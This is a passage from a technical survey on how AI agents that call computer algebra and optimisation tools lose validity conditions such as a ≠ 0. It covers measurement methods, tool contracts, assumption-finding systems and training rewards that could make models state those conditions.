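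The wording of the task needs to stay fixed. Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams under the original instructions, 10 when the researchers reworded the rule for declining, and 14 when it could label each quantity separately. Separate labels didn't consistently help on new designs.

### A paired comparison with invented numbers

In this invented example, a tester gives an agent 100 problems, each with one required condition. The agent solves every problem once without a tool and once with an algebra system at its default settings.

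| | States the condition with the tool | Omits it with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the condition without the tool | 44 | 26 | 70 |
| Omits it without the tool | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Condition recall is 70% without the tool and 52% with it. The outcome was the same in both runs for 66 problems, so the difference comes from the other 34. The agent stated the condition only without the tool in 26 of these, and only with the tool in the other eight.

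If the tool made no difference, each of the 34 problems would be equally likely to be in either group. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would then occur about 0.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Yang and Wang also used for their paired comparisons.

The tester next gives the agent 50 control problems. The agent adds an unnecessary condition to five answers without the tool and four with it. The fall in recall therefore doesn't seem to be part of a general drop in caveats.

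To find where the agent lost each of the 26 conditions, the tester reads the transcript in order and looks for the last place where the condition, or the information behind it, appears.

| What the transcript shows | Point of loss | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned that a might be zero, but the call had no case for it | call | 4 |
| The call was adequate, but the tool returned only b/a | tool | 17 |
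| The tool returned b/a with a ≠ 0, but the reply gave only b/a | answer | 5 |

The tester then repeats the 17 problems in the middle row with a tool that returns the condition. The agent states the condition in 13 of them. In the other four, it drops the condition when writing its answer. Changing the tool's settings would therefore fix half of the 26 losses.

Even where the tool dropped the condition, the model could probably have restored it, because it had stated the same condition when it worked alone.

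With only one run per setting, some of these differences would be random. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi ran part of their test three times and got the same outcome each time for 57 of 60 combinations of model, problem and tool condition. Yang and Wang found more variation over time. Opus 5 rejected one, three and none of the same 20 impossible beams on different dates in October 2026. A tester should therefore run both settings at the same time and repeat each problem.

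### Automated graders

Reading hundreds of transcripts takes time, so a tester may want to use a language model as a grader to find the missing conditions. The tester then has to measure the grader's errors. Li and colleagues, whose specialists labelled 6,292 optimisation outputs, also built two test sets for this purpose. One contains 484 correct formulations with solver code, for counting false alarms, and the other contains 1,266 formulations with a single planted error each, for checking whether the grader can find a known fault.

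Li and colleagues' detector, OptArgus, sends each formulation to specialised agents that check the objective, variables, constraints or code. It then merges the agents' findings into a short ranked list. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single call to the model it uses, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations with no reported error | 48.3% | 85.3% |
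| Planted errors: correct family ranked first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors: exact type ranked first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Real outputs: F1 for any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Real outputs: F1 for variable errors | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Real outputs: F1 for constraint errors | 0.504 | 0.579 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. OptArgus was better on every measure, but it still reported an error in about 15% of correct formulations. It also did worse on variable errors, which include lost whole-number requirements, than on constraint errors. A grader this unreliable could help people choose which transcripts to read, but its counts would be a poor measure of condition recall.

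Agreement between graders is useful but doesn't prove they are right. The three judges in the SageMath study all agreed on 97.2% of the answers they saw. Snopov and Magai also checked 30% of those answers by hand, which is better evidence. To test for dropped conditions, people should label a sample that includes answers the automatic checker has accepted.

### The missing direct measurement

No published study seems to have measured how often agents drop validity conditions between a symbolic tool and the final answer. Refai and Ahmed's constraint recall is similar, but it measures optimisation formulations rather than replies to users. In *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), language models identified 59.7% of the edge cases in software logic. This measure also resembles condition recall, but it doesn't show whether delegating to a tool caused the omissions.

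Yang and Wang's study comes closest to testing whether conditions survive because it has known limits, control problems and runs with a Python tool. Access to the tool did not detectably change how often Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1 rejected impossible designs. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs that Opus 5 accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the requested load or speed, so the model had received the limit but didn't apply it in its answer. However, the study tests whether a model rejects a specific case that violates a condition. An agent that reports x = b/a has to mention an exception that the user hasn't asked about, and it could do so at a very different rate.

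## How an agent can record, recover and state conditions

An agent can lose a validity condition in the tool call, in the tool or in the answer, so it needs a safeguard at each point. The following procedure covers all three:

1. Write down the assumptions before calling a tool.
2. Pass them to the tool.
3. Ask for conditional output.
4. Collect every denominator, root and logarithm that restricts the result.
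5. Test the excluded values with further calls.
6. State the conditions that still matter in the answer.

No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, but several systems implement parts of it. Suppose a user asks for the real solutions of ax² + bx + c = 0, where the coefficients are real numbers, but doesn't say whether a can be zero.

### Recording assumptions before the call

Before writing any code, the agent records what the question specifies and what it leaves open. Here it needs to record that a, b, c and x are real and that a may be zero. The possibility that a is zero is easy to miss because the equation looks like a quadratic, and the standard definition, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Quadratic equation*, requires a ≠ 0. An agent that classifies the problem as "a quadratic equation" may already have assumed that a isn't zero.

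*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for mathematics and theoretical physics in which the main model must record how it interprets the problem, which conventions it uses and where it expects the results to hold before it derives anything. The model writes these notes in a ledger that agents can add to but not erase, and each later step cites the entries it depends on. For example, if the derivation of the quadratic formula cites an entry for a ≠ 0, a reader can trace the final answer back to that assumption. If the user later says that a can be zero, the agent can find every step that needs to change.

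Separate language models then review the ledger. One reviewer receives a single step and the entries it cites, and is told to test special and boundary cases. It should reject a division by 2a if the step cites nothing that rules out a = 0. However, the main model chooses which steps to submit, and it might not submit a division that seems routine. Another reviewer reads the whole ledger and looks for assumptions that the main model overlooked or strengthened without adding an entry. The system withholds the answer until this reviewer approves.

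A ledger can't hold an assumption that nobody noticed. Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that "an assumption can only be scrutinized once it has been written down". The reviewers may also miss the same assumptions as the main model. The researchers used the system to derive results in string theory and did not test it on a benchmark, so they did not measure how many assumptions it catches.

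*Albilich* (Gong, Zeng and Yang, 2026), a system for mathematical research, also keeps a list of what an argument still lacks. If a proof uses a theorem that requires a ≠ 0 and nobody has established this, a verifier records the missing hypothesis as a "debt". The system can't accept the proof until a verifier clears the debt, and the agent that wrote the argument isn't allowed to clear it. Each call to an algebra system has a stated scope. A check of finitely many cases can't support a general claim unless a separate argument shows that those cases are enough.

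Albilich's verifier reads the saved code and output but doesn't rerun the computation. If the algebra system returned a formula without its validity condition, the saved output will lack it too, and the verifier has to detect the omission. Albilich solved ten out of ten test problems with algebra systems and nine out of ten without them, but this small test didn't measure whether Albilich preserved validity conditions.

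### Passing the assumptions to the tool

A tool's design can remind the model to supply its assumptions. Diehl's *Adventures in Symbolic Algebra with Model Context Protocol* describes sympy-mcp, a package that lets language models call SymPy. The model has to introduce each variable before using it, and the request that does this includes a field for assumptions such as `real`. The field can be empty, though, as in one of the package's tests in Glama's *test server*, which introduces x without assumptions.

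The package's equation solver also has a `domain` argument, which can be complex, real, integers or naturals. According to sdiehl's *solve_algebraically*, the tool's reference page, the default is complex. An agent that has written "x is real" in its notes but omits this argument will therefore get complex solutions. For example, x² + 2x + 5 = 0 has the complex solutions −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i but no real ones.

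A stricter tool would have no default and would reject a request without a domain. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026), a particle physics paper, points out that a computer algebra system can't check whether its input follows the field's conventions. The paper proposes that the model fill in a structured request with physical choices, such as masses and spins, and leave the algebra to a program. An equation solver could similarly require the model to state whether each coefficient can be zero, with "unknown" as an option.

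The reliability of such a rule depends on what enforces it, and *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels. A rule stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model doesn't follow it. A rule checked by a program fails only when the check has a bug. The strongest option is to remove the model's ability to break the rule. To get complete solutions, for example, a developer could tell the model to request them, have a program reject calls to `Solve`, or offer a tool that can run only `Reduce`. The last option prevents the model from choosing a generic answer, but `Reduce` can be slow or fail on complicated equations.

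### Preconditions and postconditions for tools

A tool contract gives a tool a precondition and a postcondition, like those in Neuper's definition of a solved problem. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks the precondition before each call and discards any result that fails the postcondition.

On a benchmark of tasks such as navigation and financial analysis, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate had an average success rate of 57.0%. The rate fell to 52.5% without the precondition checks and to 46.2% without the postcondition checks. The checks rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, for reasons such as invented identifiers, missing earlier steps and empty results. None of these reasons involves a mathematical condition, so the experiment doesn't show that contracts would preserve the condition a ≠ 0.

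A postcondition for algebra could require that every denominator in the result come with a condition that it isn't zero. A program could check this without knowing the correct answer. The formula (−b ± √(b² − 4ac))/(2a) would fail on its own and pass once the agent attached a ≠ 0. The check would miss a denominator that cancelled earlier.

Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer them from documentation and records of past calls. Agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the inferred contracts, 99.0% with handwritten ones, and 77.5% with no contracts and all 100 tools visible. The tools were artificial, and their preconditions were simple, such as having an event's identifier before updating the event.

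Records of past calls would probably help less with algebra. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest that failed calls can reveal missing preconditions, but a call that drops the condition a ≠ 0 still succeeds, so there is no failure to learn from. Documentation is more promising because Wolfram's manual states that `Solve` omits such conditions.

### Finding assumptions in generated code

A model can also put an assumption into its code without recording it. It might write `symbols('a', positive=True)` out of habit, although the user never said that `a` was positive. This declaration is an implicit assumption as *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines the term. The code relies on it, the user's request doesn't state it, and another choice would also fit the request but would make the code behave differently. The paper presents a system for finding such assumptions.

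AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the code. The model lists every decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. The system then links each decision to the lines of code that implement it. If a developer changes a decision, the system rewrites only those lines.

Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks with incomplete instructions and 676 reference assumptions. He scored the results with F1 under two matching rules. The lenient rule required only the right category, such as input validation or error handling. The strict rule also required the description to refer to the same decision.

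| Method | Lenient F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the code's comments | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Qwen and DeepSeek combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o* | 0.884 | 0.806 |

*GPT-4o also produced the reference assumptions, which may inflate its score.

The strict score matters more for validity conditions, because a user who is told only that the code "assumes something about its inputs" still doesn't know that it assumes a > 0. Input validation, which covers what the code requires of its inputs, is the category closest to a validity condition. It accounted for 49% of the assumptions Qwen missed. The models are fairly old, so current ones may do better.

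Linking assumptions to code was less reliable. On 109 assumptions that two developers had checked, the default method identified the right lines 56.9% of the time. Using a language model for this step raised the figure to 64.2%. Only 83.3% of programs still compiled after revision. Most of the failures occurred because changing one decision affected code that depended on another.

An agent can find an unwanted `positive=True` by reading the code, but not a condition that the tool will drop later. For example, Mathematica omits the case a = 0 when it runs `Solve[a x^2 + b x + c == 0, x]`, and nothing in the call shows this. The agent has to recover that case from the output or ask for a more complete result.

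### Asking for conditional output

For the quadratic, the agent should call `Reduce` instead of `Solve` and include the domain:

`Reduce[a x^2 + b x + c == 0, x, Reals]`

Without `Reals`, `Reduce` includes the case a = 0 but not the requirement b² − 4ac ≥ 0, because the quadratic formula gives complex solutions when b² − 4ac is negative. With `Reals`, the output describes only real solutions. As with ax = b, the agent still has to infer that there is no solution when none of the listed cases applies.

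Dolzmann and Sturm's *GUARDIAN* shows how an algebra system can attach conditions during the calculation. GUARDIAN is an add-on for REDUCE, a computer algebra system unrelated to Mathematica's `Reduce` command. It attaches q ≠ 0 to any expression containing a division p/q, and p ≥ 0 to any expression containing a real square root √p. For the quadratic formula, these rules give a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0.

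The add-on also combines conditions and removes impossible cases. The two roots in (√x + √(−x))/x require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x must be 0. But the division requires x ≠ 0, so the expression has no real value for any real x. Combining conditions can also shorten a result. The expression min(x, |x|) first produces seven cases, which simplify to x.

Corless and Jeffrey had concluded that computing every case was impractical because there would be too many. Dolzmann and Sturm disagree, although their evidence consists mainly of small examples. Their method can't add the logarithm to the integral of xⁿ unless someone rewrites the integration program. It can also inherit errors from the underlying system, REDUCE, which has a built-in rule that the sign of |x| is 1. That rule is wrong at x = 0, where GUARDIAN gives both 0 and 1 as the sign.

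### Collecting restrictions and testing the excluded values

If the tool has returned only the quadratic formula, the agent can search it for operations that restrict the parameters. SymPy stores a division as a negative power, so for a formula `f`, this line lists the denominators:

`[p.base for p in f.atoms(Pow) if p.exp.is_negative]`

For the quadratic formula, the search returns `[a]`. A similar search for powers of ½ finds b² − 4ac under the root. A logarithm of a real quantity would add the condition that it is positive. The agent should also search the original problem and the intermediate steps, because a denominator may have cancelled before the final formula.

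A short derivation shows why the formula has these two restrictions. Multiplying the equation by 4a and completing the square gives

(2ax + b)² = b² − 4ac.

If a = 0, the multiplication turns the equation into 0 = 0 and loses all its information. If a ≠ 0, nothing is lost, and the left side is the square of a real number, so it can't be negative. The equation therefore has no real solution when b² − 4ac is negative.

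The quadratic formula fails when a = 0, but the equation may still have a solution, whereas a negative b² − 4ac means the equation has no real solution. A list of restrictions doesn't show this difference, so the agent has to test the excluded values in the original equation.

Setting a = 0 leaves bx + c = 0, and another call returns x = −c/b. This formula has a new denominator, so the agent next sets b = 0. The equation becomes c = 0, which holds for every x if c is zero and for none otherwise. Each substitution removes a coefficient, so the process ends after a few steps.

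For a negative b² − 4ac, the agent could test x² + 2x + 5 = 0. This equals (x + 1)² + 4 = 0, which has no real solution. One example doesn't prove the general rule, but the argument about squares does. The complete result has six cases:

| Coefficients | Real solutions |
|---|---|
| a ≠ 0 and b² > 4ac | two, given by the quadratic formula |
| a ≠ 0 and b² = 4ac | one, −b/(2a) |
| a ≠ 0 and b² < 4ac | none |
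| a = 0 and b ≠ 0 | one, −c/b |
| a = 0, b = 0 and c ≠ 0 | none |
| a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0 | every real number |

Testing also identifies exceptions that come only from how a formula is written. If the original problem has an ordinary answer at an excluded value, and another form of the formula gives that answer, the agent can use that form and omit the condition.

*Imandra CodeLogician* automates a similar division into cases for software. A language model translates a program into a formal description, and a reasoning program divides the possible inputs into regions according to how the software behaves. This closed a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in accuracy on Imandra's own benchmark, but the reference answers came from the same kind of analysis, which favours the system. If the model leaves a condition out of the formal description, it won't appear in the regions either.

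### Checking a claim over a stated domain

An agent can check its list of cases with quantifier elimination, a procedure that turns a statement about some or all values of a variable into an equivalent condition without that variable. For example, "some real x satisfies ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to

(a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and b ≠ 0) or (a = b = c = 0).

These three alternatives cover exactly the four rows of the table that have a solution. If the agent had kept only the quadratic formula, the comparison would show that it had missed the solutions where a = 0. Mathematica's `Resolve` command performs this kind of elimination.

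Khaitan and Ganesh (2025), in *O-Forge*, use `Resolve` to check inequalities that language models help to prove. One example is that some constant C satisfies

xy ≤ C(x log x + eʸ) for all x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

The language model divides this domain into parts where the inequality is easier to prove, and `Resolve` checks each part. A suitable dividing line is y = 2 log x. Where y is at most 2 log x, the product xy is at most 2x log x, so C = 2 is enough. Where y is larger, x and y are both less than e^(y/2), so xy is less than eʸ and C = 1 is enough. O-Forge divides the domain further to avoid points where a denominator might be zero.

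`Resolve` returns "true" without a proof that another program could check, so the user has to trust Mathematica. The result also applies only to the statement that the model submitted, which can be missing a condition. For example, one of O-Forge's test problems asks for a proof that r + r² + r³ + … is bounded by a constant when |r| < 1. The sum equals r/(1 − r), which is 99 at r = 0.99 and grows without bound as r approaches 1. The claim is true only if the constant can depend on r, and the printed problem omits this condition.

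### Which conditions belong in the answer

An agent should state a condition prominently if the user's values could violate it and doing so would change the result. It can omit a condition that the problem already guarantees, so it may need to state different conditions for different users of the same formula.

Suppose a ball's height in metres after t seconds is 15t − 5t², and a user asks when it reaches height h. The equation is 5t² − 15t + h = 0, with the solutions

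t = (15 ± √(225 − 20h))/10.

Here a is always 5, so a warning about a = 0 would be useless. The condition on the square root matters, because 225 − 20h is negative when h is more than 11.25. The agent should state this in the user's terms, by saying that the ball never rises above 11.25 metres. It should also mention that one solution is negative if h is below zero, since the user wants a time after the throw.

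Suppose a user fits a curve to sales figures every month and solves for the point where sales reach zero. If the figures lie on a straight line, a is zero and the formula fails. This user needs the case a = 0 stated near the formula, because it could easily occur in a later month.

A rough calculation can help with less obvious cases. Let p be the probability that the user meets the exception, L the loss if the agent doesn't mention it, and w the cost of reading the warning. The warning is worth including if

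p × L > w.

If an unnoticed exception would waste an hour of work and the warning takes five seconds to read, the warning is worth including when the probability of the exception is above 1 in 720. By this measure, most short conditions are worth stating unless the problem rules out the exception.

But this calculation treats each warning separately, and a user who sees ten irrelevant warnings may skip the eleventh. Wu argues that in code review, missing an assumption is worse than listing an unnecessary one, because a developer can quickly reject the unnecessary one. That is reasonable for someone who has asked to review a list of assumptions, but someone who asked for a formula may not read a long list or know which items to reject.

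An agent can omit conditions from its answer and still keep a record of them. GUARDIAN can display every case, only the main formula with its condition, or only the formula, and it keeps the full result internally in all three modes. An agent could likewise keep the full table in its ledger and show the user only the cases that matter. Showing only the formula would again leave the user without the condition, which is a problem unless the user's question already guarantees it.

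In the original example, the user hasn't ruled out a = 0, so the answer needs to include it. The agent can combine the six cases into a short reply:

> For real a, b and c, if a ≠ 0, the real solutions are x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac))/(2a) when b² ≥ 4ac, and there are none when b² < 4ac. If a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the only solution is x = −c/b. If a and b are both 0, every real x is a solution when c = 0, and there is no solution otherwise.

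## Training models to keep and report conditions

An agent that follows a procedure for recording conditions can still skip a step. Training could make the model record them more reliably. But most training for mathematics and tool use rewards a correct final result, and a formula without its conditions usually counts as correct.

### Why a reward for the formula ignores the condition

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program gives each attempt a score, the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, use a common version with eight attempts per problem. Each attempt has an advantage

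A = (R − μ)/(s + δ),

where R is its reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model tries to solve ax = b eight times, and the reward is 1 for the formula b/a and 0 for anything else. Two attempts give b/a with the condition a ≠ 0, four give b/a alone, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each of the six correct attempts has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.46 ≈ 0.54. Training therefore encourages the four incomplete answers as much as the two complete ones. Once all eight attempts contain b/a, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem, even if it never states the condition.

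A badly designed checker could lead models to omit conditions. If it accepts only a single expression, it may reject a correct answer that lists separate cases, and training would then make such answers rarer.

### Solver rewards for optimisation problems

In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, SIRL, to write optimisation formulations and solver code. A program ran the code and scored the result.

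| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| The response has the required format | 0.5 |
| The code runs | 1 |
| The optimal value is within 0.01 of the reference | 2 |
| The value is correct and the formulation uses an advanced technique, such as yes-or-no variables (second stage of training only) | 1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1% on five benchmarks, up from 37.6% for the model it started from. But none of the points depend on whether the formulation is complete. In the fishery problem with a budget of $1,000, code without the whole-number requirement would earn all 3.5 points in the first stage, because its optimum is correct.

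A problem from Chen and colleagues shows how a model can omit a stated rule without affecting its reward. A company has to move 1,800 units of product, with at least 10 truck trips, and can use either vans or electric vehicles but not both. One trained version of the model left the either-or rule out of its formulation. With or without that rule, the least polluting plan is 10 truck trips and 14 electric-vehicle trips, which produce 1,000 units of pollution, so comparing optimal values can't reveal the omission.

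The researchers used some structural information when they prepared the training data. They prompted a language model in ten different roles and chose the answer with the most agreement on the optimal value, the direction of optimisation, and the numbers of yes-or-no and other whole-number variables. In a test with five attempts per problem, this method selected the right answer 45.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% for agreement on the value alone. But the training data kept only the optimal value, so the reward couldn't penalise a model for dropping a whole-number requirement.

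The benchmark scoring also didn't penalize errors in variable type. Chen and colleagues explain that the variables usually represented time or similar quantities, which could reasonably be whole or fractional. But better scores don't show that the model learned to preserve variable domains. In the OptArgus study, about a fifth of SIRL's outputs that matched the correct optimum still contained errors.

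PEARL trains a model to use the solver repeatedly. The model has up to eight turns, including the final answer, in which it can run code, read the output and revise its formulation. It receives 0.1 points for using the tool format, 0.2 for a readable final program and 1 for the correct optimal value. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model with the same tools and number of turns.

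Training mainly reduced failures to run code or follow the output format. Wrong optimal values made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The model's instructions also require it to check its solution against every constraint in the problem, but the model writes the check itself. If it missed a constraint when reading the problem, the check will probably omit that constraint too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a formulation with missing constraints can reach the reference optimum and receive the full reward, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

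*OR-R1* (2025) rewards the model for correct format, working code, and agreement with the majority of its own answers. This method needs no reference answer, but if most attempts omit the same constraint, the reward will favour answers that omit it.

Rewards can also target constraints. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested this on power grids, where a solution must satisfy many physical limits at once. Training on example solutions improved answer format but left constraint satisfaction essentially unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a reward for satisfying constraints produced modest improvements on some grids. The paper recommends separate reward signals for individual violations. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026), a paper on vehicle routing, describes rewards for correct constraints in solver code as underexplored.

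A simple improvement would be to run the same code on several sets of data and require the correct optimum each time. For the fishery, adding the budgets of $1,050 and $1,200 would expose both omissions described earlier. The method depends on choosing data for which each constraint affects the optimum.

### Two remedies for tool-induced myopia

*From Proof to Program* tested two ways to make GPT-4.1 rely less on code output as a substitute for reasoning. The first added a sentence after each problem telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

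The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem. One answer in each pair is preferred and the other rejected. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the model in training writes it. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

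where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The setting β controls how far the model moves from the original, and larger values keep it closer. The experiment used β = 0.5. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.405.

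The researchers made the pairs from problems that they had set aside from the evaluation:

1. GPT-4.1 solved a problem with the code interpreter and the one-sentence instruction. This was the preferred solution.
2. They selected the two longest passages of text that followed a block of code.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrote each passage twice so that it skipped some of the reasoning and relied on the code's results. The code and its output stayed the same.
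4. They kept a rewritten solution as a rejected answer only if its intermediate and final results matched those of the preferred solution.
5. They trained GPT-4.1 on pairs in which both solutions had the correct final answer.

For the problem about six consecutive integers, for example, a preferred solution could prove that the first integer can't exceed 6 and then use code to check the remaining cases. The rejected solution would report the same three sets because a search found no others. Since both answers are correct, the model can learn only from the difference in reasoning.

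The researchers evaluated both remedies on the same 1,000 problems as before, again judging the reasoning only in solutions with correct answers.

| GPT-4.1 version | Final-answer accuracy | Missing reference steps | Preferred to the unmodified version with code | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With code, unmodified | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
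| With code and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With code and preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The instructed version won 52.7% of its comparisons with the unmodified version. Two equally good versions would each win about half the time, so the improvement is closer to 3 points than to the 7 reported in the paper (from 45.6% to 52.7%). The 45.6% is the unmodified version's win rate against a different opponent, GPT-4.1 without code. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 1.9 points, which removed most of the benefit of having code.

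Preference training worked better. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and they omitted fewer reference steps than those of any other version. Accuracy rose by only six problems out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Step accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so the results are mixed on whether the reasoning improved overall.

The wording of the rejected solutions may have affected the results. The rewriting instructions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could have learned to avoid those phrases without always supplying the missing argument. A judge that reads only the solution might still prefer the new wording.

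The experiment used only one model, from April 2025, and didn't measure whether answers stated their validity conditions. If both solutions in a training pair omitted a ≠ 0, the pair wouldn't teach the model to include it. A model could also learn to write a full derivation and still leave the condition out of its final sentence.

### Training on questions with missing premises

Other researchers train models to notice when a question doesn't contain enough information. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable mathematics problems could reduce models' refusal rate on unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

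In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The researchers deleted "starting with 1", which leaves the answer undetermined. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions that had missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, and earned 1 on an unanswerable problem only for replying "I don't know". Every question included an instruction to give this reply if the model didn't know the answer.

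On a human-checked test of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 2% after ordinary training and 90% after training on the mixture. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0% to 75%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 1%. Training on the mixture also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school word problems (85% instead of 90%) and on a set of competition problems (50% instead of 57%), though its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark stayed at 72%.

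This reward isn't suitable for teaching a model to state conditions, because on an unanswerable question a correct formula in terms of the missing quantity gets no reward, just like an invented number. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed scale for questions with a missing premise.

| Response | Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
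| Gives a formula in terms of the missing quantity | 0.6 | 75 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an unsupported assumption and gives a definite answer | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents the missing information without acknowledging it | −1.0 | 0 |

They generated 120,000 training problems by removing or altering a necessary condition, and tested the models on 274 others that people had checked. About 30% of the training mixture had a missing premise. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

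| Training | Missing-premise score | School word problems | AIME competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 22.8 | 83.7% | 37.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Reward for correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Five-level reward | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at ordinary problems but much worse at handling missing premises. The five-level reward reversed the second effect but slightly lowered accuracy. However, a model that declined every question would score 50, so a score of 51.7 isn't evidence that conditional answers were common. Tong and colleagues report that the model learned early in training to decline questions, while conditional formulas and requests for information increased more slowly.

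In a smaller experiment, increasing the share of missing-premise problems from 10% to 50% raised the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but reduced accuracy on school word problems from 92.5% to 82.1%. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which trained models to ask for missing information over several turns, found a similar trade-off. A stronger time decay in the reward raised detection of missing premises from 89.4% to 93.6% but lowered the success rate from 65.9% to 61.7%.

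Some of the altered problems in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* closely resemble cases in which a domain restriction is lost. One defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for positive integers n below 10, but the model must find 11. A model that ignores the limit calculates [11] = 12 and then [12] = 28. Problems of this type remained difficult for the models in the study.

When an answer depends on a validity condition, the model can usually answer completely without asking the user for more information, which is not true of a missing premise. For ax = b, the model can give b/a for a ≠ 0 and explain what happens when a = 0. The five-level scale would reward asking whether a is zero more than giving this answer, and it might even penalise "assuming a ≠ 0, x = b/a" as an unsupported assumption. A reward for algebra should rank the complete conditional answer first.

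Tong and colleagues also used the same categories for the training reward and the test, and didn't train the model to use tools. It is therefore unclear whether the trained model would report a condition it received from an algebra system.

### Preference pairs that differ only in a condition

Preference training could target dropped conditions more directly, although this proposal is untested. Both answers in a pair would follow the same question, tool call and tool output, and contain the same formula. The preferred answer would include the required condition and the rejected one would omit it:

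- **Preferred:** "The solution is x = b/a, provided that a ≠ 0."
- **Rejected:** "The solution is x = b/a."

A developer could make such pairs by deleting the condition from a correct reply. The loss function compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, each of which is a sum over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. The answers have the same tokens up to "b/a", so those terms cancel and training depends on what comes after the formula. In the tool-induced myopia experiment, the pairs differed over entire passages, so the model could learn from many other differences in wording.

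If the preferred answer always contained an extra condition, the model might learn to add one to every formula. The training set therefore also needs pairs in which the condition is unnecessary. For example, if the user has said that a is a positive length, the preferred answer would be x = b/a alone.

The tool output should vary too. In some pairs, the tool would return b/a with the condition a ≠ 0, which the model would have to keep, while in others it would return only b/a and the model would have to recover the condition. Similar pairs could train the model to write better tool calls, for example by preferring `symbols('a', positive=True)` when the user has said a is positive and `symbols('a')` otherwise.

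### A reward that combines recall and precision

Reinforcement learning would need a reward that depends on the stated conditions. Let C be 1 if the formula is correct and 0 otherwise, and let R and P be condition recall and condition precision. One possible reward is

reward = C × (1 + F)/2, where F = 2PR/(P + R).

F is the F1 score of the stated conditions. If the answer needs conditions but states none, F is 0. If it needs no conditions, F is 1 when it states none and 0 when it states any. A correct formula earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the value of F.

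The table compares the proposed reward with one that replaces F with recall alone, using the earlier example a(b − 1)x = c, which requires a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1.

| Conditions stated with the correct formula | Recall | Precision | F | Reward with recall alone | Proposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a ≠ 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
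| Both, plus six unnecessary conditions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

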